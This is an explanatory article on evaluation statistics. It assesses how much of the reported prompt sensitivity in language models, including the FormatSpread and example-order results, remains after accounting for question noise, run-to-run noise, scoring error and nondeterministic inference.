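# How much published prompt sensitivity in language models survives an accounting for sampling noise

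## What a reported swing in answers can contain

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given, called the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is its tendency to answer differently when the wording or layout of a question changes but the meaning does not. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model several versions of the same test questions and comparing the scores. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) did this with a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each prompt showed the model four film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative" and asked it to label a fifth. Changing only the order of the four examples moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%, close to the best results known at the time.

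The spread here, the highest accuracy minus the lowest over a set of wordings or formats, is 39 points. Some or all of such a spread may be a wording effect, which is a change in the probability of an answer, or in expected accuracy, caused by rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning. But other things can add to it. A model that draws its tokens at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, which is run-to-run noise. A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test set, so a format that does well on one set of 200 questions may do badly on the next 200. This is question noise. Scoring error occurs when the software that extracts and matches answers marks a right answer wrong, or the reverse. If one wording leads a model to reply "B" and another leads it to reply "The answer is B", a strict matching rule may record a difference in accuracy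 where there is none. Finally, reporting the best and worst of many results selects for extremes of luck in both directions, which widens the spread.

The abstract of *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* similarly lists sampling methods, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation. It adds that statistical tools for handling this variation already exist, but that researchers adopt them unevenly.

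### How the claim of high sensitivity arose

The view that language models are highly sensitive to their prompts took shape between 2021 and 2024. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes four examples in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that worked well with one model often failed with another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported a spread of 76 points from changes in formatting alone. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, using 6.5 million instances. They concluded that the choice of template changes both the scores and the comparison between models. By 2025 the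 claim had a standard set of references. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites eight studies for large changes in accuracy from paraphrasing, letter case, separators, spacing and the order of answer options. The title of *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises the possibility that the sensitivity lies partly in the evaluation.

These studies changed prompts in different ways. Shuffling examples, adding spaces and paraphrasing instructions may not affect a model in the same way, so a large effect from one is weak evidence that another has a large effect.

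### Variance and standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a random draw of N questions from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on question i is

s = x + ε

where x is the average score the model would get on that question over many runs, and ε is the deviation in one particular run. Write σ² for the variance of ε on a given question. The law of total variance then splits the uncertainty of the mean score in two:

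Var(mean score) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / N

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, so the first term is question noise. E(σ²), the average of σ² over the questions, is run-to-run noise. If every answer is simply right or wrong and the model answers each question once, the two terms add up to p(1−p), where p is the accuracy. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is therefore

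√(p(1−p)/N)

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. Running each question K times divides E(σ²), the variance from sampling answers, by K but doesn't change Var(x), the variance between questions. In Miller's worked example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Running each question twice then removes a third of the total variance, running it four times removes half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

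Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same decomposition under other names. Prediction noise is the variation from generating different answers to a fixed question, data noise is the variation from sampling the questions, and total noise is their sum. Wang also counts prompt formatting and answer extraction as sources of prediction noise. That is reasonable for someone who compares two models and regards the phrasing as a nuisance, but a study of prompt sensitivity has to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run noise.

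Two wordings normally face the same questions, and this allows a paired comparison: the analyst compares them question by question, so that shared difficulty cancels. What remains depends on the questions where the two conditions differ. Suppose that wording A is right and B wrong on a share a of the questions, and B right and A wrong on a share b. The difference in accuracy is a − b, and Wang derives its variance per question as a + b − (a − b)². When the difference is small the last term hardly matters. With d = a + b for the share of questions on which the conditions disagree, the standard error of the difference is approximately

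√(d/N)

If two formats disagree on 10% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.0 point. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.05 points at an accuracy of 0.7. Wang shows that two older methods, the bootstrap (which resamples the questions) and the sign test (which checks whether the wins split evenly), give practically the same answer.

Pairing helps, but a paired difference can still be unreliable on a small test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which studies methods for answering questions on video rather than prompt wording, takes a paired difference of 1.2 points on 900 questions and recomputes it on random subsets of 200. The sign reverses in 32–36% of the subsets, and the middle 95% of the results span about 10.5 points.

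Miller makes five recommendations for comparing models that also apply to comparing prompts. The first is to report standard errors. The second is to adjust them when questions come in related groups, since ignoring the groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the naive one. Ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions likewise form 100 groups, not 1,000 independent questions. The third recommendation is to reduce run-to-run noise by averaging repeated answers or using the model's token probabilities directly. The fourth is to analyse paired differences, and the fifth is to work out beforehand what size of difference a test can detect. Under Miller's assumptions, it takes about 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. A test of 198 questions can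 detect a difference of 13.2 points with the same reliability if each question is run once, or 7.5 points if each is run ten times.

### The spread that chance alone produces

A standard error describes one score or the difference between two, whereas a published spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten, twenty or a hundred scores. That gap grows with the number of scores even if all the wordings are equally good. The chance-only spread is the spread expected if wording had no effect.

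If ten formats each have a true accuracy of 0.7 and are scored on 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.45 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is 3.08 standard deviations, so the expected spread is about 4.5 points if each format has its own questions and the errors are therefore independent. When the formats share questions, the spread depends on d, the fraction of questions on which two formats disagree. If d is 10% for every pair, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.0 point, equivalent to 0.71 points for each score (1.0 divided by √2), and the expected spread falls to about 2.2 points. In general, the expected spread with shared questions is the range factor for the number of formats (3.08 for ten) multiplied by √(d/(2N)), where N is the number of questions.

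The same calculation for other numbers of wordings and questions, again at an accuracy of 0.7, gives these expected spreads in percentage points:

| Wordings | 1,000 questions, independent errors | 1,000 questions, 10% disagreement | 100 questions, independent errors | 100 questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 10.1 |
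| 100 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 11.2 |

These are averages, and a single study's spread can easily be somewhat higher. A 15-point spread over ten formats is therefore unremarkable on 100 questions if the errors are independent, but far larger than chance would produce on 1,000.

The meaning of the paired figure depends on what causes the disagreements. If the cause is run-to-run noise, two runs of the same prompt would disagree just as often, and 2.2 points is strictly the spread expected from chance alone. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each disagreement is an effect of wording on that question. The 2.2 points is then the spread expected if wording changes raise accuracy as often as they lower it, so that no format is better in general. A model can therefore be sensitive to wording on many individual questions while its overall accuracy barely depends on the format.

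The effect of example order reported in early work on older models was real, because the swings were much larger than chance would produce. Lu and colleagues scored each order on 256 questions per dataset to save money. At an accuracy of 0.7, that gives a standard error of 2.9 points and a chance-only spread of about 11 points over 24 orders, even with independent errors. They found a spread of about 35 points. Chance would produce the 39-point spread that Zhao and colleagues found over 24 orders only if their test had about 20 questions, or about 40 if the two extremes came from all 240 prompts in that experiment. Their extreme accuracies, 54.3% and 93.4%, cannot occur on a test of 20 or 40 questions. Run-to-run noise is also an unlikely explanation, because both groups took the most probable label instead of sampling answers.

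Other numbers in the same work are less secure. Lu and colleagues report an "oracle" score, the average of the four orders out of 24 that scored best on the validation data. For the largest GPT-2 model on film reviews, the oracle is 86.1%, against 66.8% for all orders. If all 24 orders were equally good, the top four would still average about 1.43 standard errors above the mean by chance. On 256 questions that is about 4 points, even with independent errors, so most of the 19-point gain must be genuine. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the oracle is 58.2% against 55.0%. Chance could produce this whole 3.2-point gain if two orders typically disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, which is quite possible for a model that is close to guessing.

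The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly because of noise. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes this bias in the gain from picking the best member of a group for each prompt, where taking the largest estimated success rate favours positive sampling errors. One remedy it describes is to score the selected members again on separate responses. *Order Matters* (2025) applies this idea to example order. It selects the best of 128 orders on a development set, measures that order on a separate test set, and reports the result alongside the plain maximum on the test set. Selection inflates only the plain maximum, because the other score comes from data that were not used to choose the order. The same could be done for the worst order, although researchers who want to show a wide spread have little reason to do it.

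### Small tests

All of the above rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current tests are too small for this. They simulated tests with known true accuracies and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions it did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When a model answers every question correctly, or every question incorrectly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model's accuracy were certain. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, either one puts the lower limit at about 84%.

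The normal approximation makes little difference for 70 correct answers out of 100. The usual interval runs from 61.0% to 79.0% and the Wilson interval from 60.4% to 78.1%, which would not change how anyone reads a 30-point swing. The approximation can matter more in paired comparisons, because only the questions on which two wordings disagree carry information. If two wordings disagree on 5 questions out of 100 and the first gives the correct answer on all five, the difference is 5 points with a standard error of √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points. The normal approximation then gives a p-value of 0.025, which most journals would accept as significant, but the exact sign test gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

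Wang accepts the normal approximation once a test has more than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no cut-off, arguing that a sufficient size depends on context and is hard to know in advance. The example of the five disagreements supports their caution, at least when d is small.

### Near-ties and single samples

The way a model turns probabilities into an answer can make a wording effect look larger or smaller than it is. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) always takes the most probable next token, and researchers who use it usually run each prompt once. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question with a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another. Greedy decoding returns the correct answer under the first wording and the wrong one under the second, so a 2-point change in probability changes the score on this question by 100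 points. With random sampling, detecting the same shift four times out of five would take nearly 10,000 runs of each wording, by Miller's sample-size formula.

Zhao and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind behind their own results. The examples in a prompt, and their order, tended to raise or lower the probability of "Positive" for all inputs together. One prompt raised it enough to put many negative reviews above the 50% threshold. When the researchers moved the threshold to 68%, accuracy on the validation set was 94%. The bias also appeared when the model received "N/A" in place of a review and still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The prompt had shifted the point at which the model switched labels, which lowered accuracy, but the model could still tell good reviews from bad ones.

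Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, because this can increase the variance between questions and change the expected score. In his example, the probabilities of a correct answer are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding rounds each one to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. If the probabilities lie between 1/3 and 1 instead, the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. A flip is a change of answer, or of correctness, on one question between two runs or two wordings. Flips at temperature zero are still real, since anyone using a product with greedy decoding sees the full change of answer. Wang shows how much depends on the chosen measure, using two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities of 60% and 61%. Their average scores clearly differ over enough runs, but both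 score 100% with majority voting. With only one answer per question, a standard error of 7 points hides the 1-point difference.

Random sampling has the opposite problem. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 0.8, two independent samples will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In a study that ran two wordings once each on questions like this, nearly a third of the answers would flip even if the wording had no effect. Attributing those flips to the wording treats a single generation as representative of everything the prompt could have produced. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this error to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology, in which researchers treat a random sample of stimuli as if it were fixed.

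The remedy is a repeat control, which runs the unchanged prompt as often as the reworded ones to measure how much the answers vary without rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses repeated runs of the original prompt as a noise floor and tests whether the answers to an altered prompt can be distinguished from those runs. It also compares the effect of each alteration with that of harmless paraphrases. Some alterations exceed the noise floor but have no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase, so their results provide little evidence about the factor they were supposed to test.

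A repeat control should repeat both wordings. Let p be the probability of one of two answers under the first wording and q its probability under the second. Single samples from the two wordings disagree with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1−p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1−q). Subtracting the average of these two repeat rates from the disagreement between wordings leaves exactly (p − q)². If rewording lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the disagreement between wordings is 26% and the average repeat rate is 25%, so a ten-point wording effect adds only one point of disagreement. Researchers who repeated only the first wording would subtract its repeat rate of 18% and attribute eight points to rewording, most of which would come from the second wording's less consistent answers.

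So flip rates from single samples exaggerate a wording effect when there is no control, and can nearly conceal one when there is. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found the second problem in practice. One of the judges it tested gave inconsistent verdicts on more than a fifth of prompts when they were repeated unchanged, and the paper concludes that such noise generally pulls the measured effect of paraphrasing towards zero. Comparing average scores or answer probabilities over many runs avoids both problems but takes more computing.

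### Questions and verdicts

Four questions therefore apply to every published swing:

- How many questions lie behind each score, and did every wording face the same ones?
- How many times did the researchers run each prompt, with what decoding, and did they repeat the unchanged prompt as often as the reworded ones?
- How did they turn the model's output into a score, and could a change of wording have affected the scoring instead of the answer?
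- Over how many wordings did they take the highest and the lowest result, and did they measure these again on fresh questions or fresh runs?

A swing *holds up* if it is clearly larger than the spread expected from chance alone for its number of questions and wordings, and if neither run-to-run noise nor scoring error can explain it. It *holds up in part* if the wording effect survives but is much smaller than the published figure, or survives only for certain models or tasks. It is an *artifact* if it disappears under better scoring, more runs or a proper control. It is *not settled* if the study lacks the repetitions or question-level results needed to decide. A missing control does not show that an effect is false, and a swing may remain unsettled because of run-to-run noise even with enough questions to rule out question noise.

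## How much answers change when the same prompt is run again

When an answer changes after a prompt is reworded, that is evidence of a wording effect only if answers change less often when the original prompt is run again. Most hosted models don't give the same output every time at temperature zero, though many prompt studies use greedy decoding and assume that they do. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that temperature zero reduced the variation in ChatGPT's programs but did not remove it.

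### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A language model computes each token from a vast number of sums, and adding in a different order shifts the token probabilities slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this shift may change which one greedy decoding picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

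Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) attributes the changing order of additions mainly to the varying load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with traffic. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the graphics processor's cores busy. The same request can therefore go through a different order of additions at a busy hour. An identical batch would produce an identical output, but users don't control the batch. The account also argues against the common explanation that the order changes because the processor's parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time.

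Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. At temperature zero, 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 runs produced the same text. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because only the kernels had changed.

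The fix slows generation. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang inference software builds on the same kernels. Researchers can therefore remove this source of noise if they run an open model themselves, but with a closed model they depend on the provider to do it.

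Providers can also change the hardware, software or model between runs. Even a computation that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different result on another processor or software version. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, don't offer a temperature setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

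### One-letter answers and longer replies

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how often repeated runs produced the same text and how often they produced the same answer, since different texts can contain the same answer. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions and ran each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks the highest and lowest of the ten accuracies differed by 5 to 15 points. On a navigation task with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote the same text in all ten runs for only 46% of the questions but gave the same answer for 99.6%. On college mathematics, it did not write the same text in all ten runs for any question, and it gave the same answer for only half of them.

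Their abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. Both figures combine all ten runs. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the worst possible score only if every run did. A model that guessed at random among four options would show a gap of about 94 points (1 − 0.75¹⁰), even though each run would score near 25%.

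The gap still limits how often two runs can differ in whether they get a question right. The model answered each question in the gap correctly in one to nine of the ten runs. If it was correct in k runs, then k(10 − k) of the 45 possible pairs of runs differ on that question, or 20% to 56% of them. For GPT-4o on college mathematics, the gap is 44 of 100 questions, so two runs differ on 9 to 24 questions on average. On the navigation task, the gap is one question out of 250.

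Some of these conditions come close to a pure one-letter test. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 repeated its full text just as often as its answer on three tasks (navigation, geometric shapes and European history), which suggests that it replied with little more than the letter. By the same calculation, 0.5% to 3% of its answers on these tasks switch between right and wrong from one run to another. On college mathematics, where it repeated its full text for only 10% of the questions, the range is 8% to 22%.

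A longer reply has more points where two tokens are nearly tied and a rerun could pick the other one. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a one-token answer would change in 0.1% of runs and a 1,000-token answer in 63%. Atil and colleagues found that models agreed with themselves less when their replies were longer, although harder questions may cause both the longer replies and the disagreement. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic, which fits the batching explanation.

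These models are from 2023 and 2024, and low flip rates on short answers may not hold for every model. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency among small models that repeatedly gave one-letter answers to the same questions from standard multiple-choice tests.

### Sampled answers

Greedy decoding is unusual for reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that developers recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 for such models. At these temperatures, run-to-run noise is usually larger than question noise when two conditions are tested on the same questions. Wang established this for comparisons between models, using more than 100,000 pairs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from run-to-run noise. It was about a sixth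 as large in one comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks.

Repeated runs can therefore make a test much more sensitive. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang calculates how large a difference between two typical models must be to reach significance at about 50% accuracy:

| Comparison on HumanEval | One run per question | Average of many runs |
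|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Two wordings given to one model probably share more of their hard questions than two different models do, so a prompt study should gain at least as much from averaging over repeated runs as a comparison of models does. In some cases, though, question noise is larger than run-to-run noise. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run noise was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

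Wang also gives a way to predict how often sampled answers will flip between right and wrong. On most tests, a model is almost certain to solve some questions and almost certain to fail others, with fewer in between. A U-shaped probability distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, describes this pattern well. Under this distribution, two runs of the same prompt are expected to give one right and one wrong answer on a share p(1 − p) of the questions, which is 21% at an accuracy of 0.7 and 9% at 0.9. The prediction works less well for multiple-choice tests on which a model is close to guessing, where the noise is larger.

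If the flip rate is 21% and each wording gets one sampled answer per question, chance alone separates the highest and lowest scores among ten wordings by an average of 3.2 points on a 1,000-question test and 10 points on a 100-question test.

Scores on small mathematics tests vary even more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each at a temperature of 0.8, changing only the sampling seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. The paper describes variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but independent sampling on 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points (√(0.25/30)), so the larger values are probably ranges. At 30% accuracy, Wang's formula predicts a standard deviation of 5.9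 points.

Many published results rest on too few runs to account for this variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed models whose AIME'24 scores were based on anywhere from 1 to 64 runs. When they retested several reportedly improved versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores fell within the range that the original model produced by chance. They recommend at least ten runs, but even that may not be enough for a precise comparison. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that two separate sets of five runs can look different on AIME 2025.

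Hochlehnert and colleagues also report that moving a model between five computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. If each score averaged ten runs, their default, chance alone would produce a spread of about 4 points at 30% accuracy. Hardware may well have an effect, but it is probably smaller than 8 points.

### Agents that work in many steps

A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results, so a small early difference can change everything it does afterwards. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) measured this effect incidentally in *WatchPoint*, while testing a system that inspects a web application after an agent's first attempt has failed and adds its observations to the instructions for a second attempt. Their benchmark has 50 projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. If the agent fails a task twice, it gets no credit for the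 remaining tasks in that project.

The added observations cannot affect the first attempt at the task that triggers them, so first-attempt results were expected to match with and without the system. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two runs with MiniMax M2.7. The overall first-attempt pass rate differed by only 1.6 points, 18.0% against 16.4%. These totals imply that about a third of the tasks solved at the first attempt in one run failed in the other. With GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) changed.

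The two runs were not exact repeats. If the extra feedback helped the agent solve an early task, the agent could go on to later tasks that it never reached in the other run, and it would start them from different code. The 20 projects where the system was switched off in both runs give a cleaner comparison. The share of their tasks solved within two attempts was 34.5% in one run and 31.2% in the other, and one project fell from 50% to zero. The noise is real, but the exact flip rate may be somewhat lower or higher than 11.5%.

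Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to the timing of tools, not to the model's sampling. In their logs, servers started too slowly, commands timed out and file listings came back in a different order. Batching could also have contributed, because both coding models ran through hosted services.

Low accuracy limits how often results can flip, so the agents' flip rates are high for their accuracy. For sampled answers, Wang's formula predicts flips on 14% of tasks for MiniMax M2.7 and 18% for GLM-5. At temperature zero, the agents flipped at 70% to 80% of these rates. GPT-3.5's answers, which were little more than one letter long, flipped at only 3% to 14% of the rate predicted for their accuracy. Temperature zero thus removes most run-to-run noise from very short answers but little of it from long agent tasks.

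### Training seeds and sampling seeds

Researchers use "seed variance" for two things. One is the noise between runs of the same finished model, which comes from changing the sampling seed that controls its random choice of tokens. The other is the variation between models trained with different seeds, which control random choices during training, such as the initial weights.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. The standard deviation between models was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100. Scores can vary much more after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning run with three seeds and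 obtained scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the study tested. Part of it may be scoring error, because the weakest model left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

Adding questions to a test reduces the noise from sampling seeds, because chance acts separately on each question and the errors partly cancel. But a training seed can make a model better or worse on many questions at once, and Wang points out that the usual calculation of prediction noise then fails. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, significant differences between pairs of training seeds were more common than chance would explain. They were less common on HellaSwag.

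A study that tests several prompt wordings on one trained model needs to repeat the sampling but not the training. The variation Madaan and colleagues measured between training runs therefore does not estimate the noise in such a study.

### The noise to expect

The table below shows how often correctness changes between two runs of the same prompt and the expected spread over ten such runs. The figures for sampled answers use Wang's formula at the accuracy given. For the agent tasks, results within a project depend on one another, so the spread is based on differences between whole projects. The difference between runs in the score within two attempts had a standard deviation of about 24 points per project, or 3.4 points for the average of 50 projects. These figures may slightly overstate the noise because some projects received extra feedback in one of the runs.

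| Task | Length of answer | Questions | Flips between two runs | Expected spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, temperature zero (GPT-3.5, Atil and colleagues) | About one letter | 165–250 | 0.5–3% | 1–2 points |
| College mathematics, multiple choice, temperature zero (GPT-4o, Atil and colleagues) | Free text | 100 | 9–24% | 6–11 points |
| HumanEval, sampled, 50% accuracy | Short program | 164 | 25% | 8.5 points |
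| MATH500, sampled, 70% accuracy | Worked solution | 500 | 21% | 4.5 points |
| AIME'24, sampled, 30% accuracy | Up to 32,768 tokens | 30 | 21% | 18 points |
| Web development by agents, temperature zero (Yang and colleagues) | Up to 30 model calls per attempt | 820–980 | 11.5–12.7% (first attempt) | About 7 points (within two attempts) |

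## FormatSpread: 76 accuracy points from changes in formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported one of the best-known results on prompt sensitivity. They changed only the spacing, punctuation, capital letters and numbering of prompts, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points with LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta. Their method, FormatSpread, generates formats with the same meaning and estimates the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, still cites the 76-point figure as evidence that the way researchers administer a test adds substantial variance.

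### Formats, tasks and scoring

A format consists of fields such as "Passage: <text>" and "Answer: <text>". Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. If a task lists options, the format also includes a numbering style (A, B, C or I, II, III) and a wrapper such as round or square brackets.

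The researchers wrote a grammar that builds formats by choosing a value for each of these parts from a list of permitted values. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so the grammar can turn "Passage:" into "PASSAGE -" but not into "Text:". Extra rules exclude some unnatural combinations, such as a line break inside each field when the fields share a line. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

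The tests used 19 multiple-choice tasks and 34 classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Each prompt contained the instruction, one or five solved examples and a new question, all in the same format. Every format of a task had the same examples in the same order, so the choice of examples cannot explain a difference between formats. Different examples might still have produced a different spread, especially in prompts with only one example.

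The models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Most results use probability ranking, which selects the valid answer that the model assigns the highest probability. This involves no random sampling, so run-to-run noise should be very small, although the paper reports no repeated runs as a control. GPT-3.5's full probabilities were not available, so its results use exact prefix matching, which accepts an answer if the model's text begins with it.

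### The 78-point swing on task280

In task280, the model reads a short passage and decides whether it concerns a stereotype of gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Even if errors under the two formats are independent, the standard error of this 78.3-point difference is 1.4 points on 1,000 questions and would be 2.7 points on 250, so question noise cannot explain the difference.

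The same is true of the 76 points in the abstract, even though that figure is the largest of many. Four models, 53 tasks and two numbers of examples give 424 spreads, each over ten formats. If format had no effect, the largest of these spreads would be about 9 points.

Scoring error is harder to rule out. Guessing among four labels would give 25%, so at 4.3% the ranking systematically favoured wrong labels. The paper also scores the same two formats by exact prefix matching, which reverses their order, with 61.2% for the format with colons and 33.2% for the one without. Neither table names the model or the number of examples. If both describe the same setup, then for at least 56.9% of the passages the model wrote the correct label but was marked wrong under the ranking method.

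Task317 has a similar reversal. Adding a space after a double colon raises accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8% under probability ranking but, in a slightly different layout, lowers it from 54.6% to 24.5% under prefix matching. This may be because models encode a word differently when a space comes before it, and in both tasks the two formats differ in whether a space precedes the answer. The swings in score are therefore real, but they may not reflect differences in how well the model could do the task.

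### The median spread over ten formats

The median spread, 7.5 points, better represents a typical task. For each task, Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random, scored each on 1,000 questions and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. They took the median across models and numbers of examples.

If errors were independent across formats, the spread expected from chance alone for ten formats on 1,000 questions would be 4.5 points at an accuracy of 0.7 and 4.9 points at 0.5. Every format had the same questions, so a paired estimate would be more appropriate, but that requires knowing how often two formats disagreed, which the paper does not report.

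Independent sources of variation add as squares. If the effects of format are roughly normally distributed, the spread without question noise is therefore about √(observed² − chance²). This gives the following estimates in accuracy points:

| Questions on which two formats disagree | Chance-only spread | What remains of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 6.5 |
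| 50% (equivalent to independent errors at 0.5 accuracy) | 4.9 | 5.7 |

About 6 to 7 points of the median spread therefore remain after allowing for question noise. A fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and chance could produce almost none of these. In the same data, changing the format also often reversed which of two models scored higher.

Sclar and colleagues call these spreads a lower bound because ten formats are a small sample of those the grammar allows. Testing more formats on the same questions can widen the spread but not narrow it. However, noise from the choice of questions inflates the estimated spread, probably by less than 2 points for the median task.

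Another experiment suggests that the spreads are more than noise. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the prompt's format from LLaMA-2-7B's internal activations just before it answered. When given only the top two principal components of these activations, the classifier was more accurate on tasks with larger spreads. The correlation between its accuracy and the spread was 0.42 with one example in the prompt and 0.56 with five. Chance in the choice of questions would not produce this relationship.

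### Changes to a single feature

The researchers also tested changes to a single feature of a format, such as a separator or the use of capital letters, sampling 30 such changes for each of the 53 tasks. Accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under probability ranking and in 24% under exact prefix matching.

Whether these shares exceed chance depends on the sample size, which the paper does not give for this experiment. It used 1,000 questions for the ten-format comparison but only 250 for some other analyses. If changing a feature had no general effect on accuracy, these percentages of changes would still reach 5 points:

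| Questions on which two formats disagree | 250 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 25% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 26% | 3% |

With 250 questions and frequent disagreement, chance could produce both published shares. With 1,000 questions it could produce only a small part of either.

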